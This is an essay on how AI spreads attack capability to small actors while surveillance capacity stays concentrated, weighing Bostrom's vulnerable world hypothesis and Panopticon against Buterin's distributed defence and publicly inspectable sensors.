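# Widely spread AI attack capability and concentrated AI surveillance capacity

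## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) may let one person, or a handful of people, do harm on a scale that once took the resources of a state. The means of noticing such people before they act sit in fewer hands, mostly those of governments and large technology firms. Writers on security disagree about what follows. Some would accept strong central monitoring of whole populations. Others would spread defences through society so that fewer attacks succeed, or would watch only the few points that most attackers have to pass through. All of them are responding to an argument that runs in four steps:

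1. AI raises the destructive ability of many small actors, meaning individuals and small groups without the resources of a state or large firm.
2. The means of monitoring those actors belong to a few states and firms.
3. So surveillance by those few looks like the available remedy.
4. Using that remedy gives the few more power over everyone else.

AI can strengthen weak and strong actors at once. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, offers an explanation in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He points out that seizing power means overcoming everyone else, so the strongest actors are the ones to fear. Destruction doesn't require that superiority where attack is much easier than defence, so there the danger comes from the most numerous actors, who are mostly small. Watching a whole population requires reach and scale, so it is a task for strong actors.

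### The terms

*Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to do something, here something harmful, that comes from using AI instead of other available means. Suppose someone could repair a broken boiler one time in five with the manual, and three times in five with a heating engineer on the phone. The uplift from the phone call is the difference, two times in five. Amodei envisions similar help with weapons, interactive and spread over weeks or months, like that of a technical support line. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements pointed to perhaps a doubling or tripling of the chance of success in several relevant areas.

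*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the few who first have it to many others. Computing, for example, spread from industrial machines to laptops and toys. In *Innovation’s Darker Future*, Benjamin Wittes (2010) cites the Princeton bioterrorism expert Christopher Chyba, who compared that history with that of DNA synthesis. In 2002, researchers reported a complete polio virus that had taken them three years to synthesise. A year later, a different group synthesised a viral genome of similar length in two weeks.

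An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The developer cannot withdraw a downloaded copy or see how it is used. With a hosted model, the developer can refuse a request, keep a log or close an account. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) contrasts the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-4, at first for approved developers only, with BLOOM, a language model whose weights and code were open to all. It adds that open release also helps defenders, who can adapt a model quickly to a new threat. Open weights matter to the four-step argument because they speed up diffusion and remove a point at which a firm could have monitored use.

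*Monitoring capacity* is the combination of data, computing power, legal access and enforcement staff needed to detect and stop dangerous acts. If any one of the four is missing, the others are of little use. Speed enforcement on a motorway uses all four. The cameras' photographs are the data, and computers read the number plates. Legal access is the lawful power to compel, buy or intercept data about people, and here it lets the police look up the car's owner. Enforcement staff issue the fine and visit drivers who ignore it.

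Legal access is the part that most often stops at a border. Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard, gave an example in Brookings' *Confronting National Security Threats in the Technology Age* (2015), the transcript of a panel at the Washington think tank. In December 2011 a hacker calling himself OxOmar posted the details of tens of thousands of Israeli credit card holders. People commonly assumed he was a 19-year-old Saudi working from a café in Mexico. Israel, Saudi Arabia and Mexico each had some claim to deal with him, and international law did not settle which claim took priority.

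### Ability and motive

The first step of the argument draws much of its force from the observation that few people have both wanted to do great harm and been able to. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made a similar observation in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. He expected that knowledge alone would be enough to do great harm with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Because engineered organisms and tiny machines might copy themselves, the harm from a single release could grow. He called this prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In an aside, he said it was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs over 17 years, was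 a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

Amodei takes the aside in Joy's essay and makes it the main point. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. A "disturbed loner" can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot release a plague. Someone who could release one is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, discipline, and a career to lose. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated, meaning that people with more of one tend to have less of the other. The exceptions Amodei lists are Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Even Aum, which had a trained virologist, failed in its attempts to produce anthrax and Ebola.

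Amodei worries that AI could give a loner a virologist's skill. Joy thought knowledge was the last barrier, but Amodei notes that anyone can already look up a genome, and that most people lack practical know-how, including certain steps that a search engine does not supply. If he is right, publication alone never put these weapons within general reach, but an AI that patiently advises people might do so.

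Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to be evidence against a negative correlation. Amodei replies that if a successful attack requires high ability, the people who succeed will have high ability, whatever the pattern in the general population. The reply is logically sound, but it also means that evidence about past attackers can do little to confirm the correlation. His positive evidence is weaker. He notes that crimes requiring little skill, such as school shootings, do attract people with little skill.

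As more people become capable of an attack, the chance that at least one of them is willing to carry it out rises, even if nobody becomes more malicious. Suppose that one capable person in a million is willing to attack. The expected number of willing attackers, an average over many imagined repetitions, is the number of capable people times the willing share, so it is 0.001 with 1,000 capable people and 1 with 1,000,000. The chance that at least one willing attacker exists rises from 0.1 per cent to about 63 per cent.

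All of these figures are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that motive is independent of ability, so that newly capable people are exactly as willing as the old experts. Two changes to that assumption pull in opposite directions:

| Case | Capable people | Willing, per million | Share who follow through | Expected attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1 | all | 0.001 |
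| After AI, motive independent of ability | 1,000,000 | 1 | all | 1 |
| After AI, newcomers ten times as willing | 1,000,000 | about 10 | all | about 10 |
| After AI, few have the patience | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |

The third row is what a negative correlation would produce. If experts are unusually reluctant to kill, simple multiplication understates the danger from everyone else. The fourth row reflects what Amodei considers the best objection to his own view, that a model may be useful in principle to people who will never use it for an attack. A process that lasts months may take more patience than most disturbed people have, even with guidance at each step. They may also not want to use a pathogen, because it is reasonably likely to infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and has little appeal for someone with military fantasies.

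Amodei answers that this is flimsy protection. Ideologically motivated terrorists can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and a rare motive has to arise only once. Still, he thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as it becomes widely possible. He also observes that violent people copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. This suggests that the share of people willing to carry out an attack could rise or fall over time.

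Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union raised a broader version of the objection at the Brookings panel. If the capacity for violence is already enormous, he asked, why is there so little of it? A sarin attack in Tokyo killed about a dozen people, while attackers with knives at a Chinese railway station killed about three times as many. He thought that most terrorism has political aims, and that killing as many people as possible seldom serves them. This is decent evidence that motive, more than means, limits attacks that kill dozens. It bears less on attacks that kill millions, because so few people have ever had the means to carry them out. If one person in a million were willing, a group of a thousand would probably include none of them.

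### The argument before AI

Steps 1 and 3 were in print years before language models became a concern. *The Future of Violence* (Wittes and Blum, 2015) asks how to govern a world in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. It focuses on networked computers, biotechnology and robotics, which it calls "technologies of mass empowerment". One of its cases is Luis Mijangos, a hacker in Southern California who took over the webcams of women and girls and used the pictures to extort more. The FBI estimated that he had more than 200 victims, about half of them minors. A single offender could reach that many people without leaving home, and the police might never have caught him if he had lived abroad.

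Wittes and Blum see the problem as a threat to the state's legitimacy. Citizens give up some liberty to a government because it protects them, and a government that can no longer do so loses its legitimacy. The summary from their publisher, Hachette Book Group, reaches a conclusion close to step 3, that with many "little brothers" as menacing as Big Brother, protecting liberty may require strong surveillance at home and abroad. The most systematic version of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis.

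The book is less clear about who ends up stronger. William Galston, a political theorist on the Brookings panel, pointed out that on page nine new technologies reduce states' power over their citizens, while in the conclusion "the leviathan is still the best friend we've got" (the leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state). Both can be true, since a weakened state may still be the best protector available. Blum went further and allowed that states might gain the most from the new technology. Galston expected that they would, arguing that insurgents often move first but functioning states catch up, as the old order in Egypt had done within four years of the Tahrir Square protests.

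Joy had come to surveillance through a different argument. He rejected technical shields as either unachievable or as dangerous as the things they guarded against, and proposed "relinquishment", giving up some lines of research altogether. Someone would then have to verify that laboratories and companies had complied. Joy admitted that this would have to be done on an unprecedented scale, online as well as at physical sites, and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

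### Why surveillance and power are separate conclusions

A government that turns to surveillance (step 3) does not necessarily end up dominating its citizens (step 4). In his 2010 paper, the forerunner of the book, Wittes accepts something like step 3 but predicts nearly the opposite of step 4. The paper opens with a story in which a graduate student rebuilds smallpox and spreads it. The government then puts everyone with access to gene synthesis equipment under surveillance, has the machines log their use, and asks scientists to report on one another. Wittes thought that real governments would respond just as dramatically once they had to see individuals as strategic threats. He also thought that the available measures were oppressive and unlikely to do much good. He expected the lasting change to be a loss of central control, as responsibility for security spread to thousands of companies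 and universities.

Step 4 could also fail if surveillance were so tightly regulated that the people running it gained little power. For example, a speed camera that deletes every photograph of a law-abiding driver gives the police little power beyond enforcing the speed limit.

A whole section of Amodei's essay covers the reverse case, in which power is concentrated without any threat from small attackers. A government with sufficiently powerful AI might read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly. A ruler who wants that list has reason enough to build the system without a terrorist threat, so step 4 could hold even if small attackers never became dangerous.

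A serious danger also does not always lead to surveillance, even when there is a technology that would reduce the danger. Wizner gave the example of cars, which had killed between 30,000 and 50,000 people a year on American roads for as long as anyone had kept count. He suggested that automatic tickets for every speeding driver and a breath test in every ignition could bring the number down to about 2,000, but the country had decided that the loss of freedom was not worth it. He did not expect the same calm about terrorism, because an attack that killed 12 people in Paris, or three or four in Boston, had immediately led to demands that it never happen again. This kind of reaction connects the two steps that Amodei fears, in which AI-driven terrorism could kill millions and overreaction to the risk could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state".

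## The case for strong central monitoring

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, gives the fullest argument for watching everyone. While Joy had singled out three dangerous fields of research, Bostrom asks what a civilisation would need to survive any dangerous invention, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If there is a black ball in the urn, continued research will eventually draw it, and nobody can un-invent it.

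### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu.

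The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order. It has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something highly illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, and no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
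- People and states have diverse motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He sorts the ways a world can be vulnerable into four types. Small attackers cause only one of them, and domestic surveillance doesn't help equally with the others.

| Type and Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | What domestic surveillance could do |
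|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | A few people with very unusual motives | May be necessary |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states with a strong incentive to attack | Unclear, and may make matters worse |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | A great many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons | Often little, since the state can penalise polluters afterwards |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" (a physics experiment that destroys the planet) | Nobody on purpose | Little, though caution by whoever acts first could help |

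Bostrom's "easy nukes" example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Any inventive science student could then soon have destroyed a city.

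In this scenario, each attacker could destroy only one city, but hundreds of them could devastate civilisation without coordinating. Bostrom thinks that many people would do it, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or greed, or just to see what happened.

A weapon that is harder to make can still create a Type-1 vulnerability if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

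### Why weaker remedies are not enough

Bostrom's imaginary Szilard first tries secrecy. He can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap.

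Restricting materials works when an attacker needs something rare, as with nuclear weapons, but not when the ingredients are already widely available. If a weapon could be made from batteries and glass, a government could seize batteries and ban glassmaking, but old glass would still be easy to find for a long time.

Deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die or go to prison, so it would fail against the apocalyptic residual even if the police caught every offender. Caution at one laboratory helps little if another is careless, and a risk assessment reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Giving up technological development altogether would mean permanent stagnation, which Bostrom considers a catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but as a way to buy time.

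Another possibility is to reduce the number of people who want to attack. Bostrom suggests that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would require one attacker or several thousand. He treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so the number required is about as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, which is a narrow band on that scale.

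The estimate is easy to reproduce. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be at least 8,000 people today. If the number of attackers required could be anything from one upwards, with equal weight on each order of magnitude, the risk is proportional to the logarithm of the number willing. Halving 8,000 then reduces the risk by

log 2 ÷ log 8,000 = 0.30 ÷ 3.90, or about 8 per cent.

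On the same assumptions, even removing 99 of every 100 willing attackers would reduce the risk by only about half.

This calculation assumes that everyone willing to attack is able to. While a technology still requires expert skill, few people are both willing and able, and changing people's motives matters much more. Suppose one attack would be enough, and that the expected number of willing and able attackers is one. Halving that number lowers the chance that at least one exists from 63 to 39 per cent. Bostrom accepts something like this for the first years of a new technology, when closer screening of staff in a few laboratories could make a real difference.

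### Preventive policing and the High-tech Panopticon

The remaining option is to stop attackers before they act. Bostrom calls this preventive policing, in which a state monitors its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. His example of an intensive version is the High-tech Panopticon.

In Bostrom's hypothetical system, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones facing many directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most indoor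 spaces. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers that such a system could have other uses.

The design includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. AI and human overseers watch the freedom officers for abuse. In one variant, the system sends an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. Bostrom also describes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate, and each official receives only the information they legitimately need for a decision.

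He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. The random panel would take one important decision away from officials. But it would judge only the clips the software had flagged, so whoever defined "suspicious" for the software would keep a good deal of control.

### Does the cost figure hold?

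Bostrom writes that if the system cost about US$140 per person per year, it could cover everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He doesn't say which measure of GDP he means. The claim is true if world GDP per person is above $14,000, since $140 is 1 per cent of that.

| Year and measure | World output per person, roughly | US$140 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, market exchange rates | $11,400 | 1.2 per cent |
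| 2019, purchasing-power parity | $17,500 | 0.8 per cent |
| 2025, market exchange rates | $14,300 | just under 1 per cent |
| 2025, purchasing-power parity | $25,000 | 0.6 per cent |

When Bostrom published the figure, it held only at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. It now also holds at market exchange rates, though barely. Market rates are better for pricing the cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of monitoring staff.

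The larger problem is that $140 is an assumption about future prices. Bostrom doesn't estimate what the tags, data storage, computing and staff would cost. The figure is also an average. In a country with an output of $1,000 per person, the same system would take 14 per cent of GDP, so richer countries would probably have to pay for much of it.

### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts that a government would have time to build the Panopticon after a particular black ball came into view. Building it and making it reliable would take many years, while there might be only hours or days of warning. He imagines, for example, a leading laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction.

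Bostrom therefore considers building the capability in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that such a system, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", would carry some of the dangers of full surveillance, and he quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that the architecture would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people took it over.

He answers that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a crisis. This is possible, but he gives no example. The earlier project could instead leave a frightened government with a surveillance system ready to switch on. He adds that the protection might be worth even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism.

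Surveillance in most countries would not be enough if one release of a pathogen could kill billions. Bostrom writes that it would then be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the necessary controls. A state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists. Effective global governance could compel it to comply. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, he says, a superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would also suffice. This version of the remedy therefore requires both surveillance and concentrated power, although the case for one is in principle separate from the case for the other.

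### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom claims to have found a reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, but he doesn't recommend building the Panopticon. He says this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, and that other considerations may outweigh it. He offers no judgement on the overall balance. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

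He also lists dangers. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. People who thought everything they did was on record might become guarded and conventional. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime could forbid any experiment that might show a better way.

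Bostrom warns that surveillance that protects a state from its own citizens could also make it more dangerous to its neighbours, a concern that applies directly to states that already have nuclear weapons. The bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda, so stronger control at home may have made such wars worse. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify. But without a reliable way to settle international disputes, Bostrom finds it equally plausible that the net effect would be to create or worsen Type-2a vulnerabilities.

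### Human nature and the right to privacy

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that people lack the moral psychology to cope with the dangers of modern life. They add, in a passage quoted in *Moral enhancement won't work* (Andersson, 2014), that liberal democracy cannot make up for this lack. According to a *Book Review* in the journal *Humana.Mente*, they argue that as knowledge spreads, liberal democracies find it harder to monitor the power that comes with it, and would have to strengthen security at the expense of one of their basic characteristics.

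In a reply to the bioethicist John Harris, Persson and Savulescu add the premise that it is easier to harm than to benefit, which makes technological progress risky even when most people mean well. Their best-known remedy is moral enhancement, including by biological means. By Bostrom's reasoning, moral enhancement would do little against a Type-1 vulnerability unless it reached practically everyone.

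Persson and Savulescu (2022) argue more directly for surveillance in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, where they deny that it violates such a right. They define the right as a right that others not acquire information we want to keep to ourselves. They argue that acquiring information is something that happens to a person, like having an emotion, and that nobody can have a duty about a state they don't directly control. They also point out that an all-knowing God would violate everyone's privacy, yet believers call God morally perfect. Lundgren (2025) replies in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* that God and a moral right to privacy do not conflict.

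Even if Persson and Savulescu are right, their argument gives only limited support for building the Panopticon. They accept that how people gather information, and how they use it, can violate rights to one's body and property. Forcing everyone to wear a camera is a way of gathering information, and arresting people based on the footage is a way of using it. They also accept legal rights to privacy where these serve the common good. *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement* gives the example of stalking, which a state may forbid because someone who takes the trouble to follow another person for long periods probably intends harm. A citizen could argue on similar grounds that a government that follows everyone probably intends harm.

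### States that fall behind

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about technology policy, worries about the weakness of the state. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he imagines that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Society could give up privacy, put up thicker walls, or ban the glasses and create an authority to inspect everyone's eyewear. People wouldn't all agree to leave the glasses alone, because each person gains by having a pair whatever others do. Hammond thinks AI presents a similar choice. He warns that if offensive uses spread faster than defences, open access to AI could bring about the oppressive state that advocates of openness fear.

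He argues from history that individual rights have depended on strong governments. Without one, people fall back on clans, militias or whoever can keep order. In the second essay of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he predicts that AI will spread much faster through private firms than through government, and that constitutional limits will push the most extreme monitoring into private hands. Both would weaken liberal states relative to the rest of society.

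The third Foundation for American Innovation essay describes where this could lead if the American government barely adapts. By the late 2030s, neighbourhoods run their own drones and face-recognition cameras. From 2040 onwards, cities run as companies scan every vehicle at the gate. The scenario is speculative, as Hammond acknowledges, but it is a useful reminder that if the state does not monitor for dangerous uses of AI, private landlords and firms may do it, with fewer duties to respect anyone's rights.

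Hammond wants governments to adopt AI and reform themselves so that they can avoid both anarchy and despotism, a result he calls a "constrained AI Leviathan". He expects them to feel tempted by a totalitarian clampdown once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops the idea using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its society and one too weak. It recommends privacy-enhancing technology and meaningful human oversight. A state inside that corridor would have more capacity than today's states, but much less than Bostrom's worst case requires.

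Transpolitica's *Trustable monitoring* is closer to an endorsement. It lists monitoring for plans to use weapons of mass destruction among the measures needed, alongside countermeasures and efforts to give people fewer reasons to attack. It warns that without careful oversight, the monitoring could unduly constrain the public.

### Do enough people want catastrophe?

If most terrorism has political aims, as Wizner argued, few terrorists would gain from a ruined world. Groups that want destruction for its own sake are rarer and perhaps less competent. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to turn anthrax into a working weapon.

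Bostrom replies that for almost any action, however self-defeating, a large enough population will include someone who chooses it. Aum's failure is evidence that biological weapons were hard to make in the 1990s, but we can infer little from it about a weapon that is easy to make.

However, he has no data behind the figure of one in a million. If the true share were one in a billion, about eight such people would be alive. Eight could be enough for a pathogen that needs only one release, but the "easy nukes" scenario requires hundreds of people. The argument from numbers is therefore strongest for self-spreading weapons and much weaker for weapons that destroy one place at a time.

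The number of would-be attackers may also depend on surveillance itself. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Growing surveillance could then produce more attackers, which would strengthen the case for still more surveillance. Ćirković proposes limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people instead.

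Surveillance could plausibly turn some people into would-be mass killers, but a novel is poor evidence of how many. Ćirković also cites scholarship on the destructive side of totalitarian ideology, which doesn't measure this either. By Bostrom's calculation, even doubling the number of would-be mass killers would raise the risk only slightly once a weapon was easy to use. It would matter much more in the earlier period, when few people had the skill to use the weapon.

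### A single point of failure

Critics of a world authority object that one captured or mistaken institution could harm everyone at once, with no rival state to escape to or learn from. Bostrom concedes the danger and uses the phrase "single point of failure" himself. He replies that the hypothesis supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes and to settle disputes that would otherwise end in devastation. It does not support policing opinions or minor offences.

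It would be hard to keep the capacity that narrow. A tag that can detect someone building a bomb can also detect someone printing a leaflet. Bostrom himself expects a $140 system to pay for itself even without preventing a catastrophe, because it would be so useful in regular law enforcement. A government that adopted the system for that reason would use it against ordinary crime from the start.

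An authority that is able to prevent a disaster also may not choose to. Bostrom calls the solution to a "safe first strike" trivial once effective global governance exists, since the authority could prohibit the attack. But many governments subsidise fossil fuels within their own borders, even though they have the power to stop. A world authority would face lobbying and short-sightedness too, and it would have weapons. Bostrom suggests that it might keep a nuclear arsenal in case any state tried to rebuild one.

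### Whether milder measures would do

Bostrom agrees that beginning with partial measures might be prudent. His examples include tracking key biological materials and equipment, background checks in some laboratories, and stricter identity checks by biotechnology suppliers. A few closely monitored firms could also make DNA to order, replacing the open sale of DNA synthesis machines. He also supports better disease monitoring and air filtration. But he objects that such measures cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

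Ćirković thinks that people could know much more about the dangers in advance. He proposes mapping possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that researchers could identify the "black balls", technologies that could destroy civilisation, and avoid developing them. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to an owner faced with thousands of parts but not to a mechanic who knows which ones tend to fail. The comparison is generous to his proposal, because mechanics learn from many broken cars, while researchers have no case of a civilisation destroyed by its own invention to study. In a footnote, Ćirković allows that something like the Panopticon could prove necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

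Much of this disagreement depends on how wide a range of threats the protection has to cover. Bostrom rejects each weaker remedy because it would fail against some possible black ball, and "easy nukes" is designed so that nearly all of them fail. Real attackers may have to order DNA from a supplier, use a particular machine or work for months in a laboratory, and governments could then control those steps without monitoring everyone's daily life. The case for the Panopticon is strongest for a weapon that anyone could make quickly from common materials, and Bostrom does not claim to know that such a weapon is possible.

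## The case for spreading defence instead of surveillance

Bostrom's Panopticon would stop attackers through surveillance before they act. Supporters of distributed defence would instead try to make attacks fail, without watching people. They want protection to spread as widely as the threat, with many people and organisations holding and running their own defences, such as patched software or systems that clean indoor air.

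The case starts from *differential technological development*, an idea Bostrom himself proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks. It means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first, without having to stop any invention permanently. A vaccine is worth far more if it is ready a year before someone can build the matching virus than a year after, even though the world ends up with both either way. By 2019 Bostrom saw this approach mostly as a way to gain time, but Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, makes it the centre of his answer.

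### Defensive acceleration

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, called his version "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and the "acc" comes from effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of the movement's enthusiasm but wants to choose which technologies to speed up. He thought too many plans to save the world involved "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they would use it well.

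He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland, protected by mountains, leaves much power to the cantons and settles major questions by referendum, while the open Eurasian steppe produced centralised, authoritarian governments. These examples are selective, since Afghanistan is also mountainous but isn't a free society, and the Netherlands is free even though it is flat.

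Buterin is more convincing about particular policies. Making computers harder to break into gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of each hacker, and getting vaccines out quickly reduces the pressure to go after people who spread a disease. Both defences weaken step 3 of the four-step argument because they reduce the need for surveillance.

| Field | Defences Buterin favours | Why they should be open to all |
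|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Security chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs, hardened operating systems | Whoever runs a closed gateway can gather information or shut people out |
| Biology | Air filtering, far-ultraviolet light, cheap tests, masks, vaccines that local factories can make | People can check what they take, and no country has to wait for one supplier |
| Information | Crowd-written corrections, prediction markets, scam warnings | No single body gets to decide what is true |
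| Physical infrastructure | Supplies and communications that survive a broken supply chain | People can cope without a distant provider |

Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They would readily agree that someone who empties your bank account is an attacker, but may disagree about someone who posts a misleading chart. For disputed cases like the chart, he likes Community Notes, the correction system on the social network X, which displays a note only if people across the political spectrum approve of it.

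Openness matters because a defence can itself concentrate power. Buterin gives the example of email, where the fight against spam has made it very hard to start a new provider or run one's own server, so a few large companies now handle most messages. He praises Starlink, the satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected, but it has the same weakness because a single company controls it.

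He cites cryptocurrency as evidence that strong defence is possible. Anyone who could hack into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet for over a decade most of the money has not been stolen. That record is impressive, but it comes from people with an unusually strong reason to protect their computers, so it is weaker evidence that a school with ten-year-old machines and no security staff could defend itself.

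In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) responds to Bostrom's "freedom tag" by objecting that the central authority is often the source of the risk. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first example is weak because the origin of the virus is still in dispute. The second is better because people who relied on one authority for advice about masks and ventilation all got the same wrong advice.

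In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Buterin responds to the vulnerable world hypothesis. He proposes open defensive technology, so that safety doesn't depend on a dominant protector, and deliberate diffusion, so that no government or company gets too far ahead of the rest. These proposals can conflict. Diffusion limits what the strongest actors can do to everyone else, but it also puts dangerous tools in more hands. It makes people safer only if defences spread at least as fast as the means of attack.

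Buterin also accepts one strong central control. If very powerful AI might be a few years away, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. Each signature would work for every machine or for none, so a government would find it hard to exempt its own army. The scheme needs no information about individuals. Buterin considers it a stopgap, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

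### Sensors that the public can inspect

Some dangers have to be detected before anyone can respond, and detection can become surveillance. In a September 2025 essay, Buterin argued that important technology should be open, so that anyone may read and reuse the design, and verifiable, so that people can check whether a device follows it.

Suppose a railway company wants to know about fires and falls on its platforms. An ordinary police camera films everyone who passes and sends the video to a server, where officers can later search it for a face. A publicly inspectable sensor would work differently:

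1. The device analyses the picture on the spot and deletes it within seconds.
2. If it recognises an event on a published list, it sends a short message, such as "smoke, platform 2".
3. Anyone can read its software, including the list of events.
4. Members of the public choose devices at random, take them apart, and compare them with the published design.

| | Police camera network | Publicly inspectable sensor |
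|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The police or their supplier | The device, briefly, or the person who owns it |
| What leaves the device | Video of everyone | A short answer to a published question |
| Who may inspect it | Officials and the auditors they appoint | Anyone, including people who distrust the police |

The random checks in the last step are good protection against mass surveillance but poor protection for a few targeted people. Suppose a police force has secretly altered 100 of 10,000 sensors so that they record faces. If inspectors open 300 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered sensor. If the force has altered only five, to target a few people, the chance is 14 per cent.

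Health sensors raise another difficulty because even a short answer from one can reveal that its owner is ill. In a story set in 2042, Buterin imagines pocket air testers that detect a new virus and share their readings, with two techniques protecting their owners' privacy. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, people can prove that they hold a valid passport without revealing who they are. Differential privacy adds random errors to the data, so that the total is roughly right but nobody can learn much about any one person.

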